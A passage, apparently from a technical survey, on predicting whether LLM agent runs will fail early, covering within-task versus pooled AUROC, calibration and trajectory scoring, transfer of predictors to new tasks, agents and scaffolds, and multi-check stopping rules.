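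The calibration runs contain enough successes to fit Platt scaling and choose a threshold that stops at most one successful run. The developer cannot also use these runs to certify the threshold, because the threshold was chosen to perform well on the same runs.

With 234 successes, the rule can stop up to six and still earn the 95% certificate. A rule with a true survival rate of 98% would pass about 80% of the time, and one with a rate of 97% would pass only about 45% of the time. The minimum of 59 successes would cost just $177, but the 98% rule would pass only 30% of the time because it could not stop any of them. The certification runs can also provide the final Brier score and ECE, because the predictor is fixed by then.

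Ruan and colleagues give a formula for when such an investment pays off:

break-even number of runs = data cost / (saving per run − monitoring cost per run).

If the rule saves 15% of the average cost, or $0.09 per run, and monitoring costs $0.01 per run, the developer recovers the $2,322 after about 29,000 runs. If the agent is already in use and its logs contain one run of every task, the developer only has to pay for the 2,100 repeated attempts and breaks even after 15,750 runs.

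This calculation leaves out staff time and the value of runs that the rule stops but that would have succeeded. At a 98% survival rate, the agent loses 0.4 successes per 100 runs. If each success is worth $10, the loss adds $0.04 to the cost per run, which halves the net saving and doubles both break-even points.

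## Checking whether a predictor reads the run or only the task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two SWE-bench Verified issues from Django, a web framework. The same agent attempted each issue ten times, solving django-10914 nine times and django-10973 once. A predictor could ignore everything that happened in the runs and give every run of the first issue a failure risk of 0.1 and every run of the second 0.9. Its pooled AUROC over the 20 runs would be 0.900, as high as those of many published failure predictors.

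Ten runs failed and ten succeeded, which makes 100 pairs of one failed and one successful run:

| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Risk scores | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10973 | 10914 | 9 × 9 = 81 | 0.9 against 0.1, correct | 81 |
| 10914 | 10914 | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| 10973 | 10973 | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| 10914 | 10973 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.1 against 0.9, wrong | 0 |

The credits add up to 90 out of 100. But every pair within either task is a tie, so the within-task AUROC is 0.500. A developer can use the predictor to identify the harder task, but not to decide which run to stop.

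### Two parts of a pooled AUROC

Call each combination of a task and an acting model a unit, and let w be the share of failed–successful pairs in which both runs belong to the same unit. Then

pooled AUROC = w · (within-task AUROC) + (1 − w) · (cross-unit AUROC).

In the Django example, w is 0.18, and the predictor ranks 81 of the 82 cross-unit pairs correctly. The formula gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

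Real benchmarks have far more tasks, so w is tiny. With K tasks and the same number of attempts at each, w cannot exceed 1/K. For 500 tasks the limit is 0.2%, but w is only 0.068% in Silva and colleagues' runs with Laguna-XS.2, because most of the tasks are not mixed. If a predictor went from guessing within tasks to ranking perfectly within them, and nothing else changed, its pooled AUROC would rise by only 0.0003.

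A predictor could get a high pooled AUROC by recognising failing runs or by knowing only the tasks, since either ability would let it do well on cross-unit pairs.

Within-task AUROC is an average over the mixed tasks, usually weighted by each task's number of pairs. With ten attempts per task, a task with five failures has 25 pairs and a task with one failure has 9.

A predictor can score well on held-out tasks without reading the run, because the test still compares runs of different tasks and the predictor can identify hard tasks it wasn't trained on. Ge and colleagues predicted success on held-out SWE-bench Verified tasks before the agent had started, with an AUROC of 0.841, or 0.786 when they used only the problem statement.

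Many datasets have only one run per task. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, points out that w is then exactly zero. The pooled AUROC contains no same-task comparison, and no reanalysis can recover one. Zhang and colleagues' HTC results come from such data.

### Scores that ignore the run

To see how far task difficulty alone can go, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used five collections with repeated attempts:

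| Collection | Acting models | Runs | Tasks | Same-unit share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Three Llama-3 models | 80,036 | 3,591 | 0.025% |
| SWE-rebench | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 67,074 | 6,306 | 0.003% |
| LiveClawBench | 17 models | 6,834 | 134 | 0.009% |
| Silva and colleagues' runs | Laguna-XS.2 | 5,000 | 500 | 0.068% |
| Silva and colleagues' runs | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5,000 | 500 | Not reported |

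LiveClawBench covers ten domains of assistant work, and the others contain coding tasks.

Their "difficulty oracle" scores each run by the failure rate of the other runs in its unit. It had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 on SWE-agent and 0.974 on SWE-rebench. It requires earlier attempts at the task, but simpler substitutes also work. On LiveClawBench, predicting from each task's difficulty tier and domain gave a pooled AUROC of 0.826, while predictors that used the early part of the run reached only 0.732–0.752.

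Including a run's own outcome in its unit's failure rate inflates the pooled AUROC. On tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tasks with about four attempts per unit, the median pooled AUROC was 0.954 with the run's own outcome and 0.855 without it.

Bulut notes that leaving out a run's own outcome causes a different problem within tasks. The agent solved the Django issue in nine of its ten runs. The failed run has an estimated risk of 0, because all nine other runs succeeded. Each successful run has a risk of 0.11, because one of the nine others failed. The failed run always gets the lower risk, so the within-task AUROC is 0 instead of 0.5. The right reference for within-task comparisons is the unit's plain average, which is the same for all its runs.

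### Predictors that use the run

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then trained logistic regressions and boosted trees on the first turns of each run. The features included message lengths, error words, repetition, the variety of tools and the words in the text. The results on SWE-agent were:

| Turns observed | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
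| 10 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

Given one failed and one successful attempt at the same task, the predictor would pick the failed one 51.7% of the time after two turns. On SWE-rebench, between two and twenty turns, the within-task AUROC stayed at 0.494–0.501, while the pooled AUROC was 0.660–0.672.

On LiveClawBench, adding a complete run to the outcomes of other attempts raised the pooled AUROC from 0.894 to 0.923, while the Brier score stayed at 0.103. The run alone gave a pooled AUROC of 0.726. The gain is weak evidence of a run-level signal, because only 0.009% of the pairs compared come from the same unit. Each unit had only two other attempts, which give a crude estimate of difficulty, and the run may have refined that estimate. Within tasks, features of the complete run reached an AUROC of 0.587.

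Linear probes on hidden states did no better. The probes covered one, three, five and ten turns at four layers of each of Silva and colleagues' two acting models. Their mean within-task AUROC was 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2. Only one configuration, with an AUROC of 0.551, differed significantly from chance after correction for the number of tests.

The length baseline that outperformed the Laguna-XS.2 probes on pooled AUROC reached only 0.502–0.503 within tasks. Much of the token count early in a run comes from the task description, so early length depends mostly on the task.

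### Two published monitors, tested again

Weak results could also mean these predictors were poor, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested existing systems. They rebuilt Cho and colleagues' state-machine predictor, Automata, from its description. On complete SWE-agent runs, their version had a pooled AUROC of 0.806, close to the published 0.799. After one turn, its AUROC was 0.565 pooled and 0.507 within tasks.

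A test of EarlyEval, by Shi and colleagues, used its released features on SWE-rebench. Before the agent had done anything, the pooled AUROC was already as high as 0.72, while the within-task AUROC was necessarily 0.500. After one step, 14 variants had within-task AUROCs of 0.49–0.52. Even at the end of the run, none reached a within-task AUROC of 0.58, although the pooled value rose to 0.77.

This matters to someone who wants to use EarlyEval's predictor to stop individual runs, but it does not undermine EarlyEval's original purpose of making benchmarks cheaper.

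### The same pattern in reasoning models

Bulut found a similar gap in single answers to mathematics problems. The public dataset had 128 problems, each with 256 solutions written by a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. After only four tokens of a solution, a probe on the hidden states predicted the answer's correctness with a pooled AUROC of 0.849. An earlier study with a similar method had reported 0.84.

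Within problems, the same probe had an AUROC of 0.496 (95% confidence interval 0.466–0.527) when problems were weighted by their number of failures, and 0.515 when weighted by pairs. The test covered 22 problems and 5,632 solutions. The probe stayed at chance at ten positions from the 4th to the 512th token.

The pooled AUROC also fell, to 0.586 by the 16th token and about 0.55 from the 32nd onward. If the probe had detected how the solution was going, its AUROC should have risen as the model wrote more. Bulut attributes the drop to information about the question, which the first hidden states still carry but which fades as the text continues.

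Bulut then subtracted each problem's average hidden state before training, to look for a signal that a pooled probe might miss. This probe was still at chance after four tokens but reached 0.556 after 32. Separate probes for each problem found clear signals in three of the 22 problems, with AUROCs of 0.78–0.92 after four tokens. In two of these problems, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning. Run-level signals therefore exist, but here they came mostly from rare failures with an obvious form.

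Other work on single answers is divided. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested whether hidden states predict correctness better than features of the question do. Hidden states added at most about 3 percentage points of accuracy, which was within the noise. The paper plausibly suggests that a model need not represent whether its answer is correct, because correctness depends on the world as well as on the answer. In an agent's run, the environment's output adds some of the missing information to the context, which would help later predictions more than early ones.

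*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) gives the best counterexample, using a model that passes its hidden states through the same layers several times. For 73 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, a probe picked the correct one 74% of the time before the model had stated either answer. Token probabilities and question features reached 52%. The probe's interval, 64% to 83%, is wide but excludes the 50% expected from guessing. Across different questions, adding the hidden states to a baseline with question features raised AUROC by only about 0.05.

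### Why early signals are weak, and when they grow

Before the first action, all attempts at a task are identical, so every predictor has a within-task AUROC of 0.5. After that, the highest achievable AUROC depends on how much the attempts diverge. Suppose a task has a 50% chance of success, and the first action raises it to 60% or lowers it to 40%, equally often. A predictor that knows these probabilities exactly will have a within-task AUROC of only 0.60. A low early value can therefore mean that the first steps have little effect on the outcome, and a better predictor would not necessarily raise it.

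This fits the rise in the SWE-agent results. The rise also appeared among the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns, so it is not caused by short runs dropping out. Within-task AUROC for those runs went from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also trained a model directly on pairs from the same task. This change in training objective helped only a little, giving an AUROC of 0.526 after one turn and 0.547 after five.

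Weaker agents were easier to predict. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, within-task AUROC correlated at −0.66 with capability. AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest, though each model had only about 29 mixed tasks on average, so individual values are noisy. The trend was the same on SWE-agent, where AUROC was 0.636 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.569 for the 405-billion-parameter one. Weak agents may make more visible mistakes, such as repeating a command that has already failed, but the models also differ in other ways.

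FailFast seems designed around these difficulties. Wang and colleagues ignore the first 20 steps and train partly on pairs of runs of the same task. They report no within-task AUROC, though the test set has five runs of each task, which is enough to calculate it. Without it, it is unclear how much of FailFast's performance comes from the run rather than the task. For Qwen3.5-9B at the 5% limit on false aborts, the full monitor caught 39.8% of failures and a version without the recent steps caught 39.0%. At the 25% limit, the figures were 69.1% and 62.9%.

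The null result for probes covers only two models, coding tasks and the first ten turns. For Laguna-XS.2, excluding runs above 16,000 tokens reduced the number of mixed tasks from 203 to 142. That sample was large enough to rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or higher, but not one of 0.53. On complete runs by the same agents, behavioural features reached 0.656. The evidence points to a weak early signal in strong coding agents rather than no signal.

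### What would explain the high early scores of probes

Ruan and colleagues found high pooled AUROCs after a single round of TextCraft, which does not necessarily conflict with these results. Their probes may mainly have recognised difficult recipes. Their agents were also small models with short runs, and one round of such a run may reveal as much as 20 turns of a coding run.

They could separate these explanations without running the agent again. They already have probe scores for repeated attempts at each task, so they could compute the within-task AUROC. A value near 0.5 would mean that the probes mainly recognise difficult tasks. A value of 0.7 or more would mean that early failure is visible in some settings, and they could then test whether the small models or the short tasks are responsible.

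Another test is to train a probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the agent has written anything. This state is the same for every attempt at a task, so it cannot contain information about the run. If a probe trained after the first action predicts failure no better, the extra input has not improved the prediction. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports a version of this control, in which adding the last prompt state to the baseline left the contribution of the first 48 answer tokens at about 0.05.

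### Checkpoints that reveal how the run ends

A common way to test early prediction is to cut each run at a fixed share of its length, such as 25%. This leaks the run's final length, because a run of 80 turns yields a prefix of 20 and a run of 20 turns yields a prefix of 5. Failed runs tend to be longer, so a predictor that can count turns can use the length of the prefix to help predict failure.

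Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured the effect with their version of Automata. Its AUROC was 0.630 at 25% of the final length, 0.566 at a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of each run, and 0.571 at a fixed number of tokens. Final length alone scored 0.614, so it could account for most of the difference. Cho and colleagues' published result halfway through a run probably benefits from the same leak of final length.

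Checkpoints should depend only on what is known at the time, such as the number of turns, the number of tokens or the time elapsed so far. A share of the agent's step limit, as in FailFast, is also safe because the limit is the same for every run.

Later checkpoints exclude runs that have already finished. If the AUROC rises from turn 5 to turn 20, the developer should therefore check that it also rises when both values are computed only on the runs that reached turn 20.

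### Scoring the probability at every step

Within-task AUROC tests ranking only. Someone who wants to use the probabilities also needs to know whether they are right at each prefix. For this purpose Raghu and colleagues propose the Trajectory Proper Score (TPS):

TPS = Σ wₜ · S(Fₜ, Y).

Here Fₜ is the predicted probability of success at step t, Y is the outcome, and the wₜ are positive weights that sum to 1 (unrelated to the pair share w). S is any strictly proper score, written so that higher is better. With the log score, S is ln Fₜ if the run succeeds and ln(1 − Fₜ) if it fails. Because S is strictly proper, the expected total is highest when every forecast equals the true probability qₜ.

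The default weights fall in a straight line, so early forecasts count most:

wₜ = 2(T − t + 1) / (T(T + 1)).

Take an invented run of four steps that fails:

| Step | Predicted success | Weight | Log score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −2.30 | −0.92 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −1.61 | −0.48 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.69 | −0.14 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.11 | −0.01 |

The TPS is −1.55, much worse than the −0.69 from predicting 0.5 at every step. A Brier score on the last forecast alone would be 0.01, which looks excellent.

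Averaging a run's forecasts before scoring them can give inaccurate forecasts a better score than accurate ones. Suppose the true probability is 0.5 at the first step and moves to 0.7 or 0.3 at the second. Accurate forecasts average 0.6 or 0.4, which is 0.1 away from the second-step probability. A predictor that instead forecasts 0.9 or 0.1 at the second step averages exactly 0.7 or 0.3, so its expected Brier score is better.

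Raghu and colleagues scored the confidence that Gemma 4 31B stated at each step of 201 tau2-bench runs. Most values were between 0.90 and 1.00. Platt scaling changed the AUROC by only 0.010 but raised the TPS by 5.67. The exact size of that gain means little, because a forecast of 1.00 in a failed run has a log score of minus infinity unless the evaluator caps it. The rescaled confidence, however, beat a constant forecast at the average success rate by just 0.008, so the model's stated confidence contained almost no information about the outcome.

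The default weights can reward dishonest forecasts when runs differ in length. The proof that honest forecasts score best assumes weights set in advance, but these depend on T, the final length. Suppose a run has an even chance of success, and successful runs take 20 steps while failed runs take 80. The first step's weight is 2/(T + 1), which is 0.095 for successes and 0.025 for failures. The success forecast with the best expected score at that step is 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.025), or 0.79, instead of 0.5. Replacing T with the agent's step limit removes this bias because each step then has the same weight in every run.

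Runs that stop without an outcome need separate treatment. Of 500 WebShop runs in the same study, 145 reached the step limit without a known outcome. They averaged 30 steps, against about 10 for completed runs, so leaving them out would skew the sample toward easy tasks. If the benchmark counts such runs as failures, they can be labelled 0. Otherwise, the evaluator can estimate their chance of success by continuing some of them. Neither approach works for runs that a monitor stopped because they looked likely to fail, since the missing outcomes then depend on the predictions.

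A good TPS does not show that a predictor reads the run either, because a forecaster that knows only each task's success rate can also score well. The fair baseline is again a forecast that ignores the run.

### A short test protocol

1. Record several attempts at each task, enough to produce the number of mixed tasks worked out earlier, and split the data by task. Set checkpoints in turns or tokens.
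2. Train a baseline on information available before the run starts, such as the task text, the repository and any difficulty label. Train another on length alone.
3. At each checkpoint, report pooled AUROC, within-task AUROC and the same-unit share of pairs for the predictor and both baselines. Resample whole tasks to get confidence intervals, and repeat the comparison on a fixed set of runs.
4. Shuffle the outcomes within each task and retrain the predictor. The pooled AUROC that remains comes from differences between tasks. The more common check, shuffling outcomes across all runs, can't reveal this because it also breaks the link between tasks and outcomes.
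5. If someone will use the probabilities, compute the TPS with weights that don't depend on final length. Compare it with the TPS of the task-only baseline.
6. If there is only one run per task, report how much the predictor improves on the task-only baseline and make no claim about individual runs. Removing known influences from the scores first is another option. Subhnil and colleagues did this for length, difficulty, problem source and two properties of the answer.

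## Moving a predictor to new tasks and new agents

A predictor trained on an agent's past runs may have to work on new kinds of tasks, or on an agent with a new acting model or scaffold (the program that builds the prompts, runs the model's commands and returns the results). Any of these changes usually alters the success rate. A simple formula corrects for that, so the success rate should be treated separately from changes in what a failing run looks like, which new tasks and agents can also cause.

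### Correcting for a new success rate

Suppose that failed runs look as they did before, and so do successful ones, but the agent now fails more often. By Bayes' rule, a run's odds of success equal the agent's overall odds multiplied by a factor that measures how much more typical the run is of successes than of failures. That factor has not changed, so

p′/(1 − p′) = r · p/(1 − p), where r = [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

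Here p and p′ are the predicted chances of success before and after correction, and π and π′ are the old and new success rates.

Suppose an agent used to fail 40% of its tasks but fails 80% of a harder set. Its overall odds of success drop from 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 to 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so r is 1/6. A run with a predicted success of 0.80 has odds of 4. Dividing by 6 gives 0.667, or a probability of 0.40, so the predicted risk of failure rises from 0.20 to 0.60. A predicted success of 0.95 becomes 0.76, and 0.50 becomes 0.14.

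On the logit scale, the correction adds ln r (here −1.79) to every prediction. This doesn't change the order of the runs or the AUROC, so a predictor can still rank runs well after a change that ruins its calibration. Platt scaling can make this correction, with a = 1 and b = ln r, but temperature scaling can't.

The developer needs labelled runs to estimate the new success rate. With 50 runs, an error of up to one standard error could put the corrected 0.40 anywhere from 0.32 to 0.49. With 200 runs, the range is 0.36 to 0.44.

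A threshold that limits false aborts needs no correction in this case, because it depends only on the scores of successful runs. However, the share of alarms that are correct changes with the failure rate. If the threshold stops half of the failing runs and 5% of the successful ones, 87% of alarms are correct when 40% of runs fail, but only 53% are correct when 10% fail.

### New tasks

Zhang and colleagues trained HTC, their recalibrator based on token probabilities, on one benchmark and applied it unchanged to others. The acting model was GPT-4.1 throughout. These are the results for the version with the L1 penalty, compared with training directly on the target benchmark:

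| Trained on → used on | ECE, direct | ECE, transferred | AUROC, direct | AUROC, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA → HotpotQA | 0.082 | 0.070 | 0.729 | 0.732 |
| SimpleQA → StrategyQA | 0.055 | 0.064 | 0.665 | 0.681 |
| SimpleQA → GPQA | 0.102 | 0.304 | 0.706 | 0.629 |
| MMLU-Pro → StrategyQA | 0.055 | 0.028 | 0.665 | 0.689 |
| MMLU-Pro → MATH500 | 0.048 | 0.081 | 0.816 | 0.792 |
| MMLU-Pro → HLE | 0.031 | 0.504 | 0.644 | 0.645 |

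Moving from SimpleQA to HotpotQA cost nothing. Both contain factual questions, and the features of their runs overlap closely.

Moving the predictor from MMLU-Pro to HLE ruined its calibration but preserved its ranking of runs. The change in success rate is a simpler explanation than the one Zhang and colleagues give, which is that MMLU-Pro, as a multiple-choice test, involves different reasoning. A difference in reasoning should have hurt the ranking too. If roughly 10% of HLE runs succeed, as estimated earlier, an ECE of 0.504 means that the transferred predictions averaged about 0.60. The squared average gap, 0.504², accounts for 0.254 of the Brier score of 0.349. Lowering every prediction by 0.504 would therefore reduce the score to about 0.095, almost as good as the 0.090 from direct training.

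A similar adjustment would not fix the transfer from SimpleQA to GPQA. Removing the average gap would reduce the Brier score from 0.330 to about 0.238, which is no better than a constant forecast. The AUROC also fell by 0.077, so the signs of failure must differ between the two benchmarks.

Zhang and colleagues report results for all 56 combinations of a source benchmark and a different target. On average, transfer lowered the AUROC from 0.718 to 0.661 and more than tripled the ECE, from 0.073 to 0.241. Performance depended heavily on the source. Recalibrators trained on HotpotQA averaged an AUROC of 0.697 on the other benchmarks, compared with 0.576 for those trained on GPQA. The L2 version, which keeps all 48 features, transferred worse than the L1 version, with an average AUROC of 0.626. When moved from SimpleQA to MATH500, the L2 version ranked runs slightly worse than guessing, with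 an AUROC of 0.473.

### A general calibrator

Zhang and colleagues also pooled the runs from seven benchmarks, about 3,450 in total, to train what they call a General Agent Calibrator. They tested it on GAIA, which was not in the training data:

| Recalibrator | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-step confidence | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.607 |
| Trained on SimpleQA only (L2) | 0.255 | 0.273 | 0.620 |
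| Trained on GAIA itself (L1) | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 |
| General calibrator (L1) | 0.118 | 0.245 | 0.647 |

They emphasise that the general calibrator had the lowest ECE. But with only 165 GAIA runs, even perfectly calibrated predictions would typically have an ECE of up to about 0.1 with ten equal bins, so a difference of 0.024 is weak evidence of better calibration. Direct training did better on the other two measures, and the general calibrator's Brier score is close to the 0.25 from predicting 0.5 every time.

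Pooling still worked better than training on a single other benchmark, possibly in part because the seven benchmarks range from very easy to very hard, which keeps the average prediction away from the extremes. A general calibrator is a reasonable starting point for a developer with no labelled runs of the new kind, but fewer than 165 runs from GAIA itself gave a better ranking than thousands from other benchmarks.

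### A new acting model

FailFast, the text monitor of Wang and colleagues, learned only from runs of Qwen3.6-27B. They then used it on three other acting models without changing its weights. The table shows the percentage of failed runs caught at two limits on false aborts:

| Acting model | FailFast, 5% | Step count, 5% | FailFast, 25% | Step count, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (training runs) | 30.5 | 19.8 | 68.3 | 50.9 |
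| Qwen3.5-9B | 34.7 | 34.7 | 72.2 | 57.1 |
| Gemma4-31B | 27.2 | 20.8 | 57.4 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.7 | 17.8 | 44.8 | 32.5 |

Wang and colleagues refitted the alarm thresholds for each acting model, which requires labelled runs from that model. The results show that much of the ranking carried over, but not that the old thresholds would have worked. Only the acting model changed, while the benchmark and scaffold stayed the same.

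Detection was lowest on Gemini 3 Flash. At the 25% limit, step count also did much worse on Gemini than on Qwen3.6-27B, so Gemini's failures may be harder to recognise. Without a monitor trained on Gemini's own runs, it is hard to say how much the transfer itself lowered detection.

Training a monitor on Qwen3.5-9B's own runs did not clearly improve detection, which rose from 34.7% to 39.8% at the 5% limit but fell from 72.2% to 69.1% at the 25% limit.

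### A new scaffold

A predictor can have more trouble with a new scaffold than with a new model. Shi and colleagues tested EarlyEval, which stops benchmark runs once their outcome seems clear, on 37 combinations of model and scaffold. The tasks came from TerminalBench, which has 89 command-line tasks. For each combination, they excluded either all runs by that model or all runs with that scaffold from the training data.

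At a threshold of 0.85, predictions of success were right 81.8% of the time for an unseen model and 69.0% for an unseen scaffold. At 0.90, the gap was smaller (82.7% against 77.0%). Predictions of failure were slightly more accurate with an unseen scaffold (91.8% against 88.0% at 0.85), but the predictor made fewer than half as many of them.

Shi and colleagues point out that the scaffold determines the order and timing of actions in a run. Many of EarlyEval's features count actions or measure the time between them, and a new scaffold can change these numbers even if the agent is no more likely to fail.

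### An audit of confidence on unseen agents

In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) tested whether a predictor's confidence stays accurate on a new agent. The predictor followed EarlyEval's design and had no access to reference solutions. Cao used 4,989 runs of SWE-bench Verified by ten acting models, training the predictor on runs from nine models at a time and testing it on runs from the tenth. A run stopped when the predicted probability of either success or failure reached 0.95.

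Over all ten models, the predictor stopped 2,465 runs as successes with an average confidence of 0.966, and 94.6% of them succeeded. Despite this close overall match, the predictor was much too confident about GPT-5 mini. Its confidence in success averaged 0.97 for that model, but only 78% of the 235 stopped runs succeeded.

The base-rate formula did not correct this error. Cao applied it using the true success rate of each held-out model, which a developer would have to estimate. The average prediction for GPT-5 mini fell from 0.97 to 0.93, still far above 0.78.

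For predictions of failure, the correction reduces the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.106 to 0.042, but nearly all of this improvement comes from Gemini 3 Pro. All of that model's test runs were labelled as successes, probably because of a problem with the labels, so all 25 predictions of failure were counted as wrong. Without that model, the gap is about 0.042 before any correction.

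Cao then trained a predictor on eight models and compared its errors on the other two, repeating this for all 45 possible pairs. After the base-rate correction, the median difference was 0.018 for predictions of success and 0.039 for predictions of failure, both below the preset limit of 0.05. Cao concludes that there is no evidence of broad differences between agents. However, any one model appears in only 9 of the 45 pairs, so it could have a very large error without moving the median much.

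The predictor was too confident that GPT-5 mini would succeed, by a median of 0.138, and too confident that Claude Opus 4.6 would fail, by 0.111, whichever other models were in the training data. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.975 increased the error for GPT-5 mini from 0.113 to 0.170.

Task difficulty is a plausible cause, though the audit did not establish one. All ten models attempted the same 500 tasks, so the predictor could learn which tasks the other models usually solve. It would then overestimate how often a weaker model succeeds and underestimate how often a stronger one does. The corrections to the predictions for the two models fit this explanation, because they imply that GPT-5 mini succeeded less often than the models in its training data and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded more often.

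A second test used 15,889 TerminalBench runs by 29 models with the same scaffold. Predictions of failure transferred well, with a median error of 0.010 over the 27 models that had enough of them. The predictor almost never gave a confident prediction of success, and gave none for GPT-5 mini. For Claude Opus 4.6, 80% of its predictions of failure were right, but there were only 45 of them, too few to tell whether the earlier error had recurred. A developer who adopts a new agent should therefore check the predictor's confident predictions on that agent directly, with predictions of success and failure checked separately, because an average over other agents can hide a large error.

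### Why a probe cannot move to another model

Text monitors and behavioural predictors can take a new agent's runs as input, but a linear probe's weights define a direction that separates failures from successes in one model's activations. A model trained from a different starting point may represent the same information just as clearly, but along an unrelated direction. Two random directions in a 3,584-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular (their cosine typically has a magnitude of about 0.017), so the old probe would do little better than chance.

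A model fine-tuned from the same base changes less. If the two classes form round clouds of equal size, the AUROC depends on the distance d between their centres, measured in standard deviations:

AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Rotating the relevant direction by an angle θ reduces the d that the old probe sees to d·cos θ. An AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to d = 1.81. After a rotation of 30°, d is 1.57 and the AUROC is still 0.87.

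Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured how well probes that detect harmful requests transfer between models. Tsatsos took probes from four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on another model's written reasoning.

The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on new kinds of prompt from the training benchmark, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from other sources. The old thresholds worked less well. At their default threshold, the probes wrongly flagged 29–42% of harmless but alarming prompts in the base models and 38–68% in the reasoning models.

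*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* similarly found that a probe can still rank well when its calibration worsens. The 2026 paper trained a probe on an early checkpoint of OLMo3-7B to predict the model's performance on six benchmarks. The probe's AUROC stayed between 0.73 and 0.76 on later checkpoints. Adding a large amount of random noise to a later checkpoint's weights cut the model's actual score from 0.498 to 0.292, but the predicted score fell only from 0.516 to 0.456. The early probe's AUROC barely changed, from 0.763 to 0.751.

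Reinforcement learning can hurt a probe's performance more. In the coding experiment mentioned earlier, from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, refitting the probe recovered only about half of the lost performance, because the information had become harder to read from the hidden states.

None of these three studies predicted agent failure. They suggest that an old probe may still rank runs well after a modest update to the acting model, but that its probabilities and thresholds need checking. Switching to a different base model requires a new probe.

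### What to relabel first

The first labelled runs should go into a small calibration set. The developer runs the new agent once on each of about 100 tasks of the new kind, labels the outcomes and applies the old predictor unchanged. This gives the new success rate, the size of the calibration error and a rough AUROC. If half of the runs fail and the true AUROC is 0.80, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.045. A set of this size would therefore reveal a drop to 0.65 but could easily miss a drop to 0.75.

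Adjusting only the constant b in Platt scaling is safer when there are only a handful of successes or failures. With 40 or 50 runs of the rarer outcome, the developer can fit both parameters. Fitting b to the outcomes is better than calculating it from the two success rates, because fitting also corrects errors that don't come from the difference in those rates. Confident predictions still need a separate check, since one constant may fit the average run but be wrong for predictions near 0 or 1.

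Thresholds come next because they need more data. A limit on false aborts depends on the scores of successful runs, so the developer has to collect enough successes from the new agent. By the earlier calculation, the developer needs at least 59 successes not used to choose the threshold to promise that 95% of successful runs won't be aborted. Ruan and colleagues don't let a check stop any runs when there are too few successes to support its limit, which is a sensible default for an agent that has just changed.

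A developer can usually wait to collect new training data until the calibration set shows that the predictor's ranking has deteriorated. Wang and colleagues trained FailFast on 3,850 runs, and their results with Qwen3.5-9B suggest that repeating this for a new acting model may bring little benefit. Recalibrators are easier to retrain, and a few hundred runs of the new kind may be enough. But a probe for a new base model needs training data first. The developer can train a provisional probe by replaying old transcripts through the new model, but the labels on those transcripts reflect how often the old agent failed, so the new agent's runs should replace the old transcripts as new runs accumulate.

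## Acting on a failure prediction

Once a predictor works on the developer's agent, the developer can use it to stop runs, restart them, correct them midway, or decide beforehand which tasks to allocate compute to. Each use has different requirements, and a predictor that saves tokens by stopping runs can still do harm when it triggers corrections.

### Stopping a run

The simplest rule stops a run as soon as its predicted risk crosses a threshold. But each check can stop a run that would have succeeded, so false aborts accumulate. If two checks each flag 2% of the runs that would have succeeded, together they stop 2% if they flag the same runs and 4% if they flag different ones. Six such checks could stop as many as 12%.

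Ruan and colleagues therefore choose the thresholds for the first six rounds together:

1. Put 20% of the tasks in a calibration set, 20% in a validation set and the rest in a test set.
2. Give each round a minimum survival rate for successful runs: 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, 0.98, 0.99 or 1.0, where 1.0 turns the check off.
3. In each round, take the successful calibration runs still in progress. Set the lowest threshold that meets the minimum survival rate with 95% confidence.
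4. Simulate all six checks on the validation runs for each of the 6⁶ = 46,656 combinations of survival rates.
5. Keep the combinations whose overall survival is at least two percentage points above the target, and use the one that saves the most tokens. If none qualifies, stop no runs.

With 60 successful calibration runs, for example, the threshold can stop one of them if the minimum is 0.90 and none if it is 0.95. A threshold that stops no successful runs can still be useful, because failing runs may score above the highest-scoring success. A minimum of 0.98 can't be met with 60 successes, so that check stays off.

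The table shows the percentage of generated tokens saved at two survival targets, compared with the best rule that checks only once:

| Environment and acting model | One check, 90% | Six checks, 90% | One check, 95% | Six checks, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1 | 60.2 | 25.8 | 45.0 |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0 | 34.7 | 10.7 | 17.2 |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9 | 47.3 | 14.3 | 26.8 |
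| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2 | 35.9 | 8.0 | 20.6 |
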